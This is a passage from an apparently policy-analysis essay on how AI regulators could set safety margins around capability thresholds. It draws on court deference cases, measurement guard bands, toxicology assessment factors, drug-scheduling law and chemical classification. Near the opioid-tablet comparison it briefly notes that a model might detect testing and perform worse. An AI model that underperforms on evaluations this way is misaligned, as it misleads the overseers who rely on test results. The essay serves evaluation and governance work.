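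The court upheld the EU ban in 2002. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, and did not have to wait for more research or for people to fall ill. But they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture." They needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, with advice from excellent, independent and transparent experts. They could depart from their committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Beyond that, the judges looked only for manifest errors. Segnana defends this division of labour, arguing that scientists can assess a risk but politicians should decide whether society will accept it.

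The same court, since renamed the General Court, would hear a developer's challenge under the AI Act. If it followed *Pfizer*, it would probably treat the general point that tests can understate ability as conjecture. The file at the start of this section is stronger because it shows that the test allowed only one attempt and that a similar model gained 40 points from fine-tuning. An official who also found runs that ended just short of success would have evidence about this particular model.

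*Pfizer* does not set a minimum probability. A 10% cut-off could survive if real evidence supported the estimate of 17%, while an unsupported estimate of 60% could fail. The analogy is limited because the court gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. Releasing downloadable weights is similarly irreversible, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, so an official would have a weaker case for acting early against one.

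### What American judges would check

American courts also give agencies considerable freedom to make scientific predictions. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol under a law covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The Environmental Protection Agency could not show that lead from cars alone had harmed identifiable people. The court held that danger does not require actual harm, and that the agency could draw conclusions from trends and imperfect data. An agency's freedom depends heavily on the wording of its statute, as the Supreme Court's Benzene decision showed four years later. Congress would therefore help officials by writing "could enable" instead of "enables" in a capability clause.

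In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Court was reviewing a reassuring prediction by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Deference therefore protects an official who clears a dangerous model as well as one who restricts a harmless one.

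Later the same month, the Court showed the limits of this deference in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The federal road safety agency had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it was no longer sure the rule would do much good. The Court held that an agency must connect the evidence to its choice, and that merely citing "substantial uncertainty" was not enough. An official who cleared a model or ruled against it because its true ability was uncertain would make the same mistake.

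Judges would still give weight to the agency's estimate of what a novice team could do with the model, because *Loper Bright* did not end deference on questions of fact. To earn that weight, the official should answer the developer's best evidence and record the starting probability and its source, the test's catch rate, the cut-off, and the consequences weighed in setting it.

A judge who finds the agency's explanation inadequate will normally send the case back to the agency without deciding whether the model can break into anything. But the judge may also cancel the restriction in the meantime, and a better explanation will come too late if the developer has already published the weights.

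## Safety margins

Suppose a model breaks into 38 of the 100 programs and the legal threshold is 50. An official who distrusts the score could rule that every model scoring above 35 crosses the threshold. The safety margin is the deliberate gap between the legal threshold and the score at which the ruling changes, in this case 15 points. A judge will want to know why the margin is 15 points rather than 5 or 30.

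An official may want a margin to allow for measurement noise, such as sampling error, or for the elicitation gap. The margin can also allow for new scaffolds and cheaper computing, which may raise what a professional team can achieve with the model before the agency next tests it.

Each problem has its own remedy. Testing on more programs reduces noise, better elicitation narrows the elicitation gap, and more frequent testing leaves less time for new gains. If a statute sets a single 15-point margin to cover all three, a developer that pays for 1,000 programs instead of 100 gets no credit. If the agency starts testing twice as often, nobody knows how many of the 15 points to remove. Noise can also push a score up or down, whereas the elicitation gap and later gains only make it too low.

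### Guard bands

Inspectors who check speeds, weights and machine parts have long had rules for handling noise in their measurements. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to these rules from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines a guard band as the interval between a limit and the reading at which the inspector's decision changes.

The guard band can be on either side of the limit. A factory that wants to protect its customers accepts only parts that measure well within the limit. Police who want to avoid fining innocent drivers fine only those whose measured speed is well above it. In one of the guide's examples, a radar gun has a standard uncertainty (the typical size of its random error) of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 kilometres per hour, the police need a reading of about 107.

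ISO 14253-1, the international standard for checking machined parts, specifies which side of the limit the guard band goes on. Under its current edition, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying." A supplier that has to prove a part meets the specification must measure it at least a guard band inside the limit. A customer that wants to prove the part is faulty must measure it at least a guard band outside the limit. Readings in between fall into an "uncertainty zone," where neither can prove its case.

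By default, the party with the burden of proof must be 95% sure, which usually takes a guard band of 1.65 standard uncertainties. Earlier editions used 2, but according to the current one, that could raise production costs unnecessarily. The rule also gives parties a reason to measure carefully, because a more precise instrument narrows their guard band.

For a model with a true success rate of 50%, the standard uncertainty of a score on 100 programs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The guard band is therefore about 8 points. A developer that must prove its model is below the threshold needs a score of 41 or less, and an agency that must prove a crossing needs 59 or more. With 1,000 programs, the guard band shrinks to 2.6 percentage points.

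A guard band is a cut-off probability converted into points. A 10% cut-off gives a guard band of about 1.28 standard uncertainties, or 6 points. The guard band already allows for the harm of missed crossings, so the official should not add points for that. The conversion assumes, as the ISO standard does, that the official had no opinion about the model's capability before the test.

### Correcting a score that is always too low

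A guard band can't correct an error that always goes in the same direction. The OIML guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. The elicitation gap is a systematic error, so the official has to estimate it and add it to the score before applying any guard band.

EU food inspectors follow this order when testing for mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce in foods such as grain and nuts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2782* (2023) allows for the fact that a laboratory may not extract all the toxin from a sample. The laboratory can measure the shortfall by adding a known amount of toxin to a clean sample. If it finds only 70% of what it added, it divides its results by 0.7. Evaluators could use positive controls in the same way to measure and correct the shortfall in an AI test.

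The laboratory allows for noise after making this correction. The authorities reject a batch only if the corrected result is still above the limit after they subtract the expanded uncertainty, which is about two standard uncertainties. Suppose the limit is 5 micrograms per kilogram and the laboratory measures 4.2, which would pass without the correction. Dividing by 0.7 gives 6. Subtracting an expanded uncertainty of 0.8 leaves 5.2, so the authorities reject the batch.

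For quick screening tests, laboratories instead set the cut-off below the legal limit, so that at most 5% of samples at the limit pass. Samples above the cut-off get a full analysis. A similar rule applies to ergot, a fungus that contaminates cereals. If the first subsample contains more than half the legal limit, the laboratory has to examine another and use the average.

A capability law could copy this arrangement. If a system scored 25, its developer might have to allow fine-tuning and a longer test, but the score would not yet count as crossing the legal threshold.

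Under the food rules, if the official result is clearly over the limit, a trader also can't overturn it with a second result that is over the limit but too imprecise to prove it. An agency could treat a developer's retest the same way.

### A score of 38 out of 100

For the model that scored 38, the standard uncertainty is about 4.9 points, so the guard band is again about 8. The official can be 95% sure that the success rate under the tested set-up is above 30%, and 95% sure that it is below 46%. The agency would need the lower figure to be above 50% to prove a crossing, while the developer would need the higher figure to be below 50% to prove that the model is under the threshold. The official therefore rules that the model is below the threshold, whichever side has the burden of proof.

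Now suppose the official adds 10 points for what a professional team could get out of the model:

| Rule | Figure compared with 50 | After adding 10 points | Allowance needed to change the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency must prove a crossing | 30 | 40: does not cross | More than 20 points |
| No guard band | 38 | 48: does not cross | 12 points |
| Developer must prove there is no crossing | 46 | 56: crosses | More than 4 points |

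The 10-point allowance changes the ruling only if the developer has the burden of proof. Its size then determines the ruling, since an allowance of 3 points would clear the model but one of 5 would not. Researchers have measured gains from zero to more than 60 points, so an official could cite one to support almost any ruling. The statute or the agency therefore has to specify where the allowance comes from.

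The developer could try to win by testing more programs. If the model broke into 760 out of 2,000, the upper figure would fall from 46% to 39.8%, and adding 10 points would leave it just below the threshold. But that takes 20 times as much testing. Fine-tuning the model would be more useful because it would show how much of the allowance is justified. If fine-tuning raised the score only to 40%, and positive controls suggested that at most one more point was available, the upper figure would be about 49% and the model would be below the threshold. If fine-tuning raised the score to 60%, the agency could prove that the model had crossed the threshold without any allowance.

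### Toxicology's tens

Toxicologists have worked with a similar gap since the 1950s. They can't poison people to find a safe dose, so they give animals different doses and look for the highest one with no observed harm. They then divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If the highest dose with no observed harm in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5. These divisors are called assessment factors.

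Regulators may divide again if important evidence is missing, such as a study of the effects on offspring. Since 1996, American pesticide law has required an extra factor of 10 to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. The rule works like a rebuttable presumption, because a manufacturer can remove the factor by supplying the evidence. An AI agency could similarly add 10 points to every score until the developer submitted a proper fine-tuning result.

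The factors of 10 were largely a judgement at first. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954. Later research gave the factors some support. Small animals generally clear chemicals from their bodies faster than people do, relative to their weight. EU guidance on industrial chemicals therefore divides by 4 for rats and 7 for mice, and then by 2.5 for other differences between species, which gives a total of 10 for rats and 17.5 for mice. Studies of medicines suggest that a factor of 10 for differences between people covers most healthy adults, but it may not cover newborn babies or people whose genes make them slow to break down a particular substance.

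Critics object that multiplying several cautious factors produces a far more cautious result than anyone chose. Suppose each gap is typically about threefold (√10), and a factor of 10 is enough in 95% of cases. If two such gaps are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a combined factor of 51 is enough in 95% of cases, but multiplying the two factors of 10 gives 100. With four such gaps, 1,000 is enough, but multiplying gives 10,000.

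Other critics think the factor of 100 may be too small. It has no separate allowance for people exposed to several chemicals at once, and the limit it produces depends on the quality of the animal study. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a group of ten animals has a 35% chance of showing no harm. A poor study can therefore produce a higher "safe" dose than a good one, just as weak elicitation produces a lower hacking score. Many regulators now prefer to fit a curve to all the results and start from a cautious estimate based on it, so that a small study leads to a stricter limit.

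An official with several uncertain allowances can avoid the compounding problem by combining the uncertainties before adding a guard band. Suppose the elicitation gap is probably about 10 points, with a standard uncertainty of 6, and the noise in the score is 5. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points, and the guard band is about 13. Adding the gap and the guard band to the model's score of 38 gives an upper figure of 61. Adding a separate guard band for each uncertainty would give about 66.

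Toxicologists can still use a 1980 comparison between rats and people because human biology barely changes. AI testing lacks this advantage, so last year's comparison between examiners and attackers may already be misleading.

### Buffers in company frameworks

AI developers once used numbers of this kind in their own safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer in "effective compute," which is training compute adjusted for better training methods, so that tests would detect a problem while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. The policy also called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model could therefore use up a factor of 4 between tests, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a factor of 5, so a single one could have exceeded the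 remaining margin.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had found that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right buffer. Anthropic instead required its testers to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how future improvements would affect the results.

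The same revision extended one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to test thoroughly and improve methods. The change trades off two parts of the margin. Capabilities can grow more between assessments, but the elicitation gap at each one is smaller if staff use the extra time well.

The July 2026 version of the policy, which was completely rewritten in February, has no numerical buffer. Anthropic now promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Regular reports can show that a model is approaching a threshold, but they don't determine how close it can safely get.

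Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the idea of early warning but omits those figures. For the most serious capability levels, the company sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may reach the level before the next assessment. The framework also refers to a "safety buffer" but doesn't give its size.

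In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind tied the alert threshold to its early-warning tests. Under the current version, it may also draw on expert opinion and other information, which makes the threshold less dependent on one unreliable score but harder for outsiders to check. If a model reaches the threshold and the company decides that the model is still far from the dangerous level, it may change the threshold. That is sensible if the test has turned out to be too easy, but a developer that changes the threshold after a model has reached it should have to publish the old level, the new level and the reason.

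Under Google DeepMind's framework, the right allowance also depends on who is trying to draw out a model's abilities. The company accepts that other people may put much more effort into this than its own testers do, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes a partial exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up that research with its models. Google's own progress is therefore useful evidence of what the models can do. The April version also adds "Tracked Capability Levels," which are lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks, with proportionate safeguards. For a model just below the top level, this is less drastic than a large margin that triggers every safeguard at once.

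OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August 2026, it relied on a margin it didn't quantify. A company can run its own safeguards with such a margin, but a developer facing a legal ruling would have trouble planning for a margin of unknown size. The margin in the EU's Code of Practice has the same weakness.

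### Calibrating an allowance from past gaps

An agency could base its safety margin on a register of past rulings instead of guessing. For each model, the register would list the official score, the best score a reference team could have reached with the methods available at the time, and the best score such a team could reach by the next test. The difference between the first two scores is the elicitation gap, and the difference between the last two is the later gain.

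In an invented example, the register holds 20 models with elicitation gaps of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 25 and 40 points. A new model that scores 38 needs a gap of at least 12 to reach the threshold of 50. Five of the 20 had a gap that large, so, ignoring noise, the probability that the new model crosses is about 25%. That would trigger a duty with a 10% cut-off but not one with a 40% cut-off. A model that scores 20 needs a gap of at least 30, which only one of the 20 had, so its probability is about 5%.

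This method uses the whole record instead of a fixed allowance, so it includes the rare gap of 40 points that an average would hide. But 20 models is a small sample. If 5 of them had a large enough gap, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

The register would also be misleading if it included only the gaps that somebody noticed. Researchers are more likely to publish a new scaffold that adds 40 points than one that adds nothing, which would make the typical gap look too large. But if nobody retests a model, its gap may look like zero. The agency could avoid both errors by choosing old models at random each year and retesting them with current methods. The mycotoxin rules similarly require laboratories that use screening tests to include in every batch at least two samples with a known amount of toxin, and to recalculate the cut-off at least once a year.

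Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing models. A rise from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by six, from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 2. The same sixfold increase would take a model from 2% to 11%, or from 38% to 79%. An agency with enough data could check whether past gaps are more consistent in points or in odds. It should also keep separate records for separate dangers, because a gap in hacking ability is weak evidence about the gap in biology.

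The allowance for later gains depends on when the system will next be tested. In AISI's illustration, each halving of the price of computing adds 5.4 points to what an attacker can achieve on a fixed budget. If prices halved every year, an agency that tested every six months would need an allowance of 2.7 points for this effect, and one that tested every two years would need 10.8. New scaffolds would add more. Copies of a downloadable model can't be recalled after the next test, so the allowance has to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use them. The agency has to forecast the gains over that period, and past gains are only a limited guide.

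If the allowance is too large, the threshold stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose an agency adds 40 points to every score because one past model gained that much. A developer with the burden of proof would need a score of 4 or less out of 100 to show that its model is below the threshold, so a model could cross it by breaking into the five easiest programs. In effect, the agency would have lowered the threshold from 50 to about 10 without the legislature's approval.

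The agency can check whether its margin is too large by applying it to older models that skilled people have spent years trying to improve. The margin is too large if it would have put many of them over the threshold of 50 when they never came close to that score. The legislature should also state whether the danger begins at 50 or the threshold already includes some caution. Otherwise, the drafters may lower the threshold from 60 to be safe, the agency may add 10 points to the score for the same reason, and the examiner may round up.

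Sometimes the evidence is too poor to justify any particular margin. In 2002, a US Environmental Protection Agency review recommended that the combined factor for a chemical should not exceed 3,000. It advised against setting a safe dose if four or more areas of uncertainty each needed the full factor of 10. An AI agency could have a similar rule. If the official could only narrow the allowance to somewhere between 0 and 40 points, the agency would order better elicitation and temporary safeguards before making a final ruling.

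## Precedents from drug control

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, American officials place dangerous drugs on five lists, called schedules, based partly on each drug's "potential for abuse." A new drug can have a high potential for abuse before anyone has abused it, just as an AI model can have a capability that nobody has misused.

Drug officials have some advantages over officials who test AI models. A molecule stays the same and can't respond to being tested, and chemists can measure how much of it is in a tablet. Even so, underground chemists have invented new drugs faster than the government could study them, and Congress has responded with several shortcuts that drafters of an AI law may want to copy.

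### Eight factors and two agencies

Under section 811 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21* (2018), the Attorney General must consider eight factors before adding a drug to the schedules or removing one:

1. its actual or relative potential for abuse
2. scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. the history and current pattern of its abuse
5. how widespread, lasting and significant the abuse is
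6. the risk to public health
7. how likely it is to cause dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on a schedule (roughly, one chemical step away from it)

In practice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates the science for the health department, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, makes the final decision. The health department's scientific findings bind the DEA, and the DEA can't control a drug if the health department recommends against it. If the health department recommends control, the DEA must still find substantial evidence of a potential for abuse and offer a hearing.

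Officials use several kinds of evidence to judge a new drug's potential for abuse, because no single test measures it. Chemists compare the drug's structure and its action in the brain with those of known drugs. Researchers check whether animals will work for doses of it, and whether animals trained to recognise a known drug respond to the new one in the same way. In human studies, experienced recreational users rate how much they like the drug without knowing whether they have taken it, a familiar drug or a placebo. If people are already using the drug, officials also look at police seizures, hospital visits and deaths.

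An AI agency could similarly combine benchmark scores, fine-tuning results, trials with novices and reports of real attacks. But a model that performs below its ability can distort every test the agency runs, while a fault in an animal study rarely affects a human study.

The division between the two agencies is worth copying. Executive Order 14409 seems to let the NSA director both set and apply the threshold. If a separate scientific body made binding findings about a model's abilities, the government would have a harder time restricting the model for political reasons.

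The health department's veto is more dangerous to copy, because a new scaffold can overturn a negative finding about a model, whereas a finding that a molecule doesn't act on a particular part of the brain stays true. An AI law could make the scientific body's positive findings binding but let the enforcement agency order another test after a negative one.

The schedules also mix hazard with usefulness. Heroin and fentanyl both have a high potential for abuse, but heroin is in Schedule I, the strictest, while fentanyl is in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use. An AI law could also have several levels with different duties, but a model's usefulness should affect only those duties, not the ruling on what the model can do.

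### One step from the finished drug

Some chemicals are dangerous mainly because of what people can make from them. The DEA can schedule an immediate precursor to a drug without making any of the usual findings about abuse of the precursor itself, and can place it in the same schedule as the drug or a less strict one. For example, Schedule II includes chemicals that manufacturers turn into methadone and pethidine, two opioid painkillers.

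The closest AI equivalent is a downloadable model that scores 20 on the break-in test but 60 after cheap fine-tuning. The stated-actor clause already covers that model if the programmers can afford the fine-tuning. Under precursor law, the DEA can't schedule a chemical solely because it is a precursor of a precursor. A similar limit would be useful in an AI law, which could cover the model that attackers fine-tune without covering every earlier model and dataset that contributed to it.

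The analogy to immediate precursors is weaker for general-purpose models. The Controlled Substances Act defines an immediate precursor as a chemical used or produced mainly to make a controlled drug, whereas most people who fine-tune a general-purpose model have no interest in hacking. Pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine, is a better comparison. Congress didn't put it on a schedule. In 1996 it authorised a limit on how much a shop could sell in one transaction, and in 2006 it replaced that limit with stricter rules on sales. For a useful model that fine-tuning could make dangerous, the equivalent might be checks on customers who want to fine-tune it.

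### "Substantially similar"

A chemist can avoid the schedules by slightly changing a listed molecule. Congress tried to prevent this with the Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a "controlled substance analogue" as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it. The definition has three parts:

- The substance's chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
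- Its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug.
- The seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

The word "or" before the last part makes it unclear how many of the parts prosecutors must prove. In the Supreme Court case *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted that it had to prove a similar structure and either a similar effect or a claimed or intended one. The justices assumed this reading was right without ruling on it.

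Stephen McFadden had supplied a video shop in Virginia with "bath salts," white powders that he compared to cocaine. Some of his labels stated that the contents were not for human consumption. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show that he knew the law controlled it, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was, even if he didn't know its legal status. Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough, and asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

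McFadden also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague. The Court replied that requiring proof of the defendant's knowledge reduces that problem, but it didn't decide whether "substantially similar" is itself too vague. In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a later challenge from sellers of XLR-11, a synthetic drug meant to imitate cannabis. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), told the Supreme Court that chemists on both sides had agreed that no objective standard for similarity existed. The trial judge had told the jury to give "substantially similar" its everyday meaning.

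The petition is one side's account, but it also shows why prosecutors want a flexible standard. The government announced that it would control one synthetic cannabinoid starting in March 2011, and sellers switched to another before then. By the time Congress banned that one in July 2012, they had begun moving to XLR-11.

An AI agency could use similarity to deal with copies. If a model has crossed the threshold, the law could presume that fine-tuned versions of it have too, unless their developers prove otherwise. This rule would be fairly clear, because the agency could usually tell from the weights which model a copy came from. For models that different companies trained separately, similar structure is poor evidence of similar ability, because two models of the same design and size can have learned very different things. The agency could still use structural similarity to decide which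 of these models to test first.

Courts have rejected claims that the Analogue Act is too vague, partly because prosecutors must prove what the seller knew. A capability determination doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, so an AI agency couldn't use the same defence if a developer challenged the phrase "substantially similar" as vague. The agency can give developers fairer warning by ruling on the model before any duties or penalties apply.

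### Controlling a whole class

In February 2018 the DEA stopped scheduling new versions of fentanyl one at a time and temporarily placed an entire class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. It defined the class by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, regardless of the resulting substance's effects. The class contains thousands of chemicals, many of which nobody has studied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

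In 2020 the DEA asked the health department to evaluate fentanyl-related substances as a class under the usual eight factors. Throckmorton (2021), in *The Overdose Crisis*, testified for the FDA that this was impossible. Data on effects and harms existed for fewer than 30 of the substances, which would be under 3% of the class even if it had only 1,000 members. Some of the tested substances did not activate the brain's main opioid receptor. Small changes to an opioid's structure can even reverse its effect. For example, naloxone, which reverses overdoses, is structurally similar to oxycodone, a painkiller that can cause them.

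Congress made the control permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*. The Act lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances in the class, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

Westlake (2025), an emergency physician who describes himself as the policy's main architect, argues that it prevents deaths by discouraging chemists from creating new drugs. *Synthetic Opioids*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that police were encountering fewer unlisted fentanyl analogues, but it did not determine why.

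The main objection to the class definition is that it includes harmless compounds and perhaps future medicines, while missing dangerous opioids that are chemically unrelated to fentanyl. In *The Leadership Conference Opposes S. 331, the HALT Fentanyl Act*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cites Todd Coleman, who received a mandatory ten-year sentence for selling 30 grams of cocaine. A local laboratory had reported that the cocaine contained three illegal fentanyl analogues, but none was illegal, and the DEA had long known that one was not dangerous. His case is better evidence that laboratories misapply chemical rules than that the class is too broad. Few people have gone to prison under the class definition, at least in its early years. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* counts two federal trafficking sentences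 in the 2019 fiscal year and one in 2020.

A compute threshold is also a class-wide rule, and it has the same two faults. Congress could instead have defined the opioid class by effect, which would have been closer to a capability threshold. A 2019 bill would have done this by controlling all drugs that activate the main opioid receptor.

The 2025 Act has no quick way to release a harmless substance from control, although the government's 2021 proposal did. Under that proposal, the health department would have looked mainly at the substance's action on the opioid receptor, and considered three other factors only where evidence existed. If the substance had little potential for abuse, the Justice Department would have had to remove it from the schedules within 90 days. An AI regulator that uses a compute presumption should follow the proposal by stating what evidence a developer needs to rebut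 the presumption and setting a deadline for its decision.

An exit would still be harder to design for models. A laboratory can check whether a compound activates a known receptor, and if it doesn't, the compound probably won't act like fentanyl. A model has no comparable part that an examiner can check to rule out hacking ability.

### Emergency orders

The 2018 fentanyl order relied on a power that Congress created in 1984 for urgent cases. The DEA can place a substance in Schedule I temporarily if this is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety." It has to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, the extent of abuse and the risk to public health. It doesn't have to wait for a full scientific evaluation, but it must notify the health department and consider any comments the department makes. The FDA checks whether anyone is using or testing the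 substance as a medicine.

The DEA must give 30 days' notice before issuing a temporary control order, which expires after two years. It can add one more year if it has begun the process for permanent control. Congress can extend an order further. It did so several times for fentanyl-related substances, which stayed under temporary control for more than seven years.

An AI agency would find a provisional ruling with reduced findings and an automatic expiry date very useful. It could rule that a model provisionally crosses the threshold when one credible evaluator has recovered a high score, for instance, and then complete the other tests. But most of the details would have to change:

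- **Evidence.** The three drug factors depend heavily on abuse that has already happened. An AI agency often has to act before release, so it needs to be able to rely on test results.
- **Notice.** A developer could publish a model's weights during a 30-day notice period, and the order would then achieve little. The agency would need to stop publication during that time.
- **Length.** Two years is longer than many models stay on the market. OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra's hacking ability in 25 days, so a limit of 60 days, renewable once, might be enough for that kind of test.

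Temporary orders scheduling a drug are exempt from judicial review. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted this partly because a defendant can still challenge the order in a criminal trial. A developer that obeys an order under an AI law would have no such trial, so the law should let developers challenge orders in court immediately.

### Testing until the protection fails

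Drug companies sometimes make opioid tablets hard to crush or dissolve, because people who abuse opioids often want to snort or inject them. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) recommends how to test such tablets. This nonbinding guidance is the closest thing in drug regulation to elicitation.

Testing begins in the laboratory. Staff try to defeat the design with simple and sophisticated methods, and record how much effort this takes. They may ask people who abuse opioids how they would defeat it. Once a method works, staff don't need to try a more sophisticated one. The company then measures how quickly the altered drug enters people's blood, and has experienced users compare its effects with those of a drug that people are known to abuse. After the product goes on sale, the company studies whether abuse has fallen.

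An AI examiner could report results in the same way, as a record of what each level of effort achieved. Suppose testers with the same budget as the three programmers get these results:

| Work done so far | Total spent | Programs broken into |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions and no tools | $100 | 20 |
| Better instructions and a debugger | $3,000 | 31 |
| Ten long attempts at each program | $13,000 | 44 |
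| Fine-tuning on public accounts of break-ins | $60,000 | 60 |

The testers can stop at $60,000, because the model has crossed the threshold of 50 within the $100,000 limit. The table is also more useful than a single score because it covers other actors. A novice team with $3,000 would probably stay below 50. If fine-tuning became ten times cheaper, the official would know which row to revise.

If the score were still 44 after $100,000, it would be much weaker evidence than a failed attempt to defeat a tablet. The FDA's testers know how much opioid the tablet contains, so they can measure how much a method has released and how much is left. Nobody knows how much hacking ability a model has, so testers can't tell how much they have failed to elicit. Unlike a tablet, a model might also detect that it is being tested and perform worse.

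The tests also differ in purpose. The FDA already knows that an opioid is dangerous and tests how well the tablet deters abuse, which is like testing how easily users can get past a model's refusals. A capability determination disregards refusals, so an AI agency should apply the FDA's method to the model's underlying ability instead.

### Opana ER

Opana ER was a slow-release version of the opioid oxymorphone. Its manufacturer, Endo, redesigned the tablets in 2012 to make them harder to manipulate, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Asks Endo to Remove Opioid From Market* (2017). The FDA (2017) found that abuse then shifted significantly from snorting the drug to injecting it. Health officials linked these injections to HIV and hepatitis C, which can spread through shared needles.

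In March 2017, the FDA's outside advisers voted 18–8 that the benefits of the redesigned drug no longer outweighed its risks (UPI, 2017). In June, the agency asked Endo to stop selling it. This was the first time the FDA had made such a request about an opioid because of abuse. Endo agreed the next month.

In 2013 the FDA refused to let Endo describe the tablets as abuse-deterrent, because the evidence didn't show that they would meaningfully reduce abuse. But it did let Endo sell them, and the full danger became clear only when people used them. The 2015 guidance warns companies that blocking one route of abuse can push people towards a riskier one, as happened with these tablets. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, the FDA has since advised that a generic version of an abuse-deterrent opioid must be no easier to abuse by any route than the original.

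AI safeguards could have the same effect. If a company makes its hosted model refuse more hacking requests, some attackers may switch to a downloadable model, where no company can see their activity. The company would then log less misuse while total misuse stayed the same or grew. A regulator therefore has to look at attacks across the whole market and test a model by every route attackers could use, including fine-tuning.

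Monitoring is likely to work less well for AI than it did for Opana ER. Doctors could ask infected patients what they had injected, but the victim of a computer break-in usually can't tell which model the attacker used, if any. Five years after the redesign, the FDA also got the tablets off pharmacy shelves, but nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them.

### Approval puts the burden on the company

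The government must prove a drug's potential for abuse to restrict it by ordinary scheduling. A company that wants to sell a drug as a medicine must prove that it is safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA must refuse approval if the evidence is insufficient. So if a molecule hasn't been studied, the DEA can't restrict it by ordinary scheduling, and a company can't sell it as a medicine. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before release, which would put AI developers in much the same position as drug companies.

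Drug companies can meet this burden because the FDA approves a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the user decides how many tokens to spend on a task. Approval doesn't require proof that a drug never causes serious harm. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the company can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. The FDA can often accept this uncertainty because doctors report rare side effects after approval and patients don't try to cause them. Attackers do look for the rare conditions in which a model succeeds, so a small remaining probability is more worrying than it is for a drug.

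Congress has also linked drug approval to scheduling, and the combination suits AI better than either process alone. If a company's application suggests that a new stimulant, depressant or hallucinogen has potential for abuse, the FDA must pass that information to the DEA. If the health department then recommends control in Schedules II to V, the DEA must issue a rule within 90 days of the recommendation or the drug's approval, whichever is later. The rule takes effect immediately, and the company can comment and ask for a hearing afterwards. The company supplies much of the evidence, government scientists judge it, and a separate agency rules by a fixed date. An AI law could use the same sequence, provided that government scientists can run their own tests as well as read the developer's.

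## Precedents from chemical hazard classification

The EU's inventory of chemical hazards covers more than 100,000 substances, many of which have never been fully tested for safety, so regulators often have to decide what a missing or negative result means. Chemical classification is more like a capability determination than drug scheduling is, because it considers only the harm a substance can do, while drug schedules also consider medical usefulness.

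The criteria come mainly from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which the United Nations first published in 2003. Countries adopt it through their own laws. The EU did so in 2008 with the Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation.

### From test data to label

In most cases the manufacturer or importer classifies its own substance. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on the Application of the CLP Criteria* (2017) describes four steps. The company gathers the available information about hazards, checks whether it is relevant, reliable and sufficient, compares it with the criteria for each type of hazard, and decides which categories and warnings apply.

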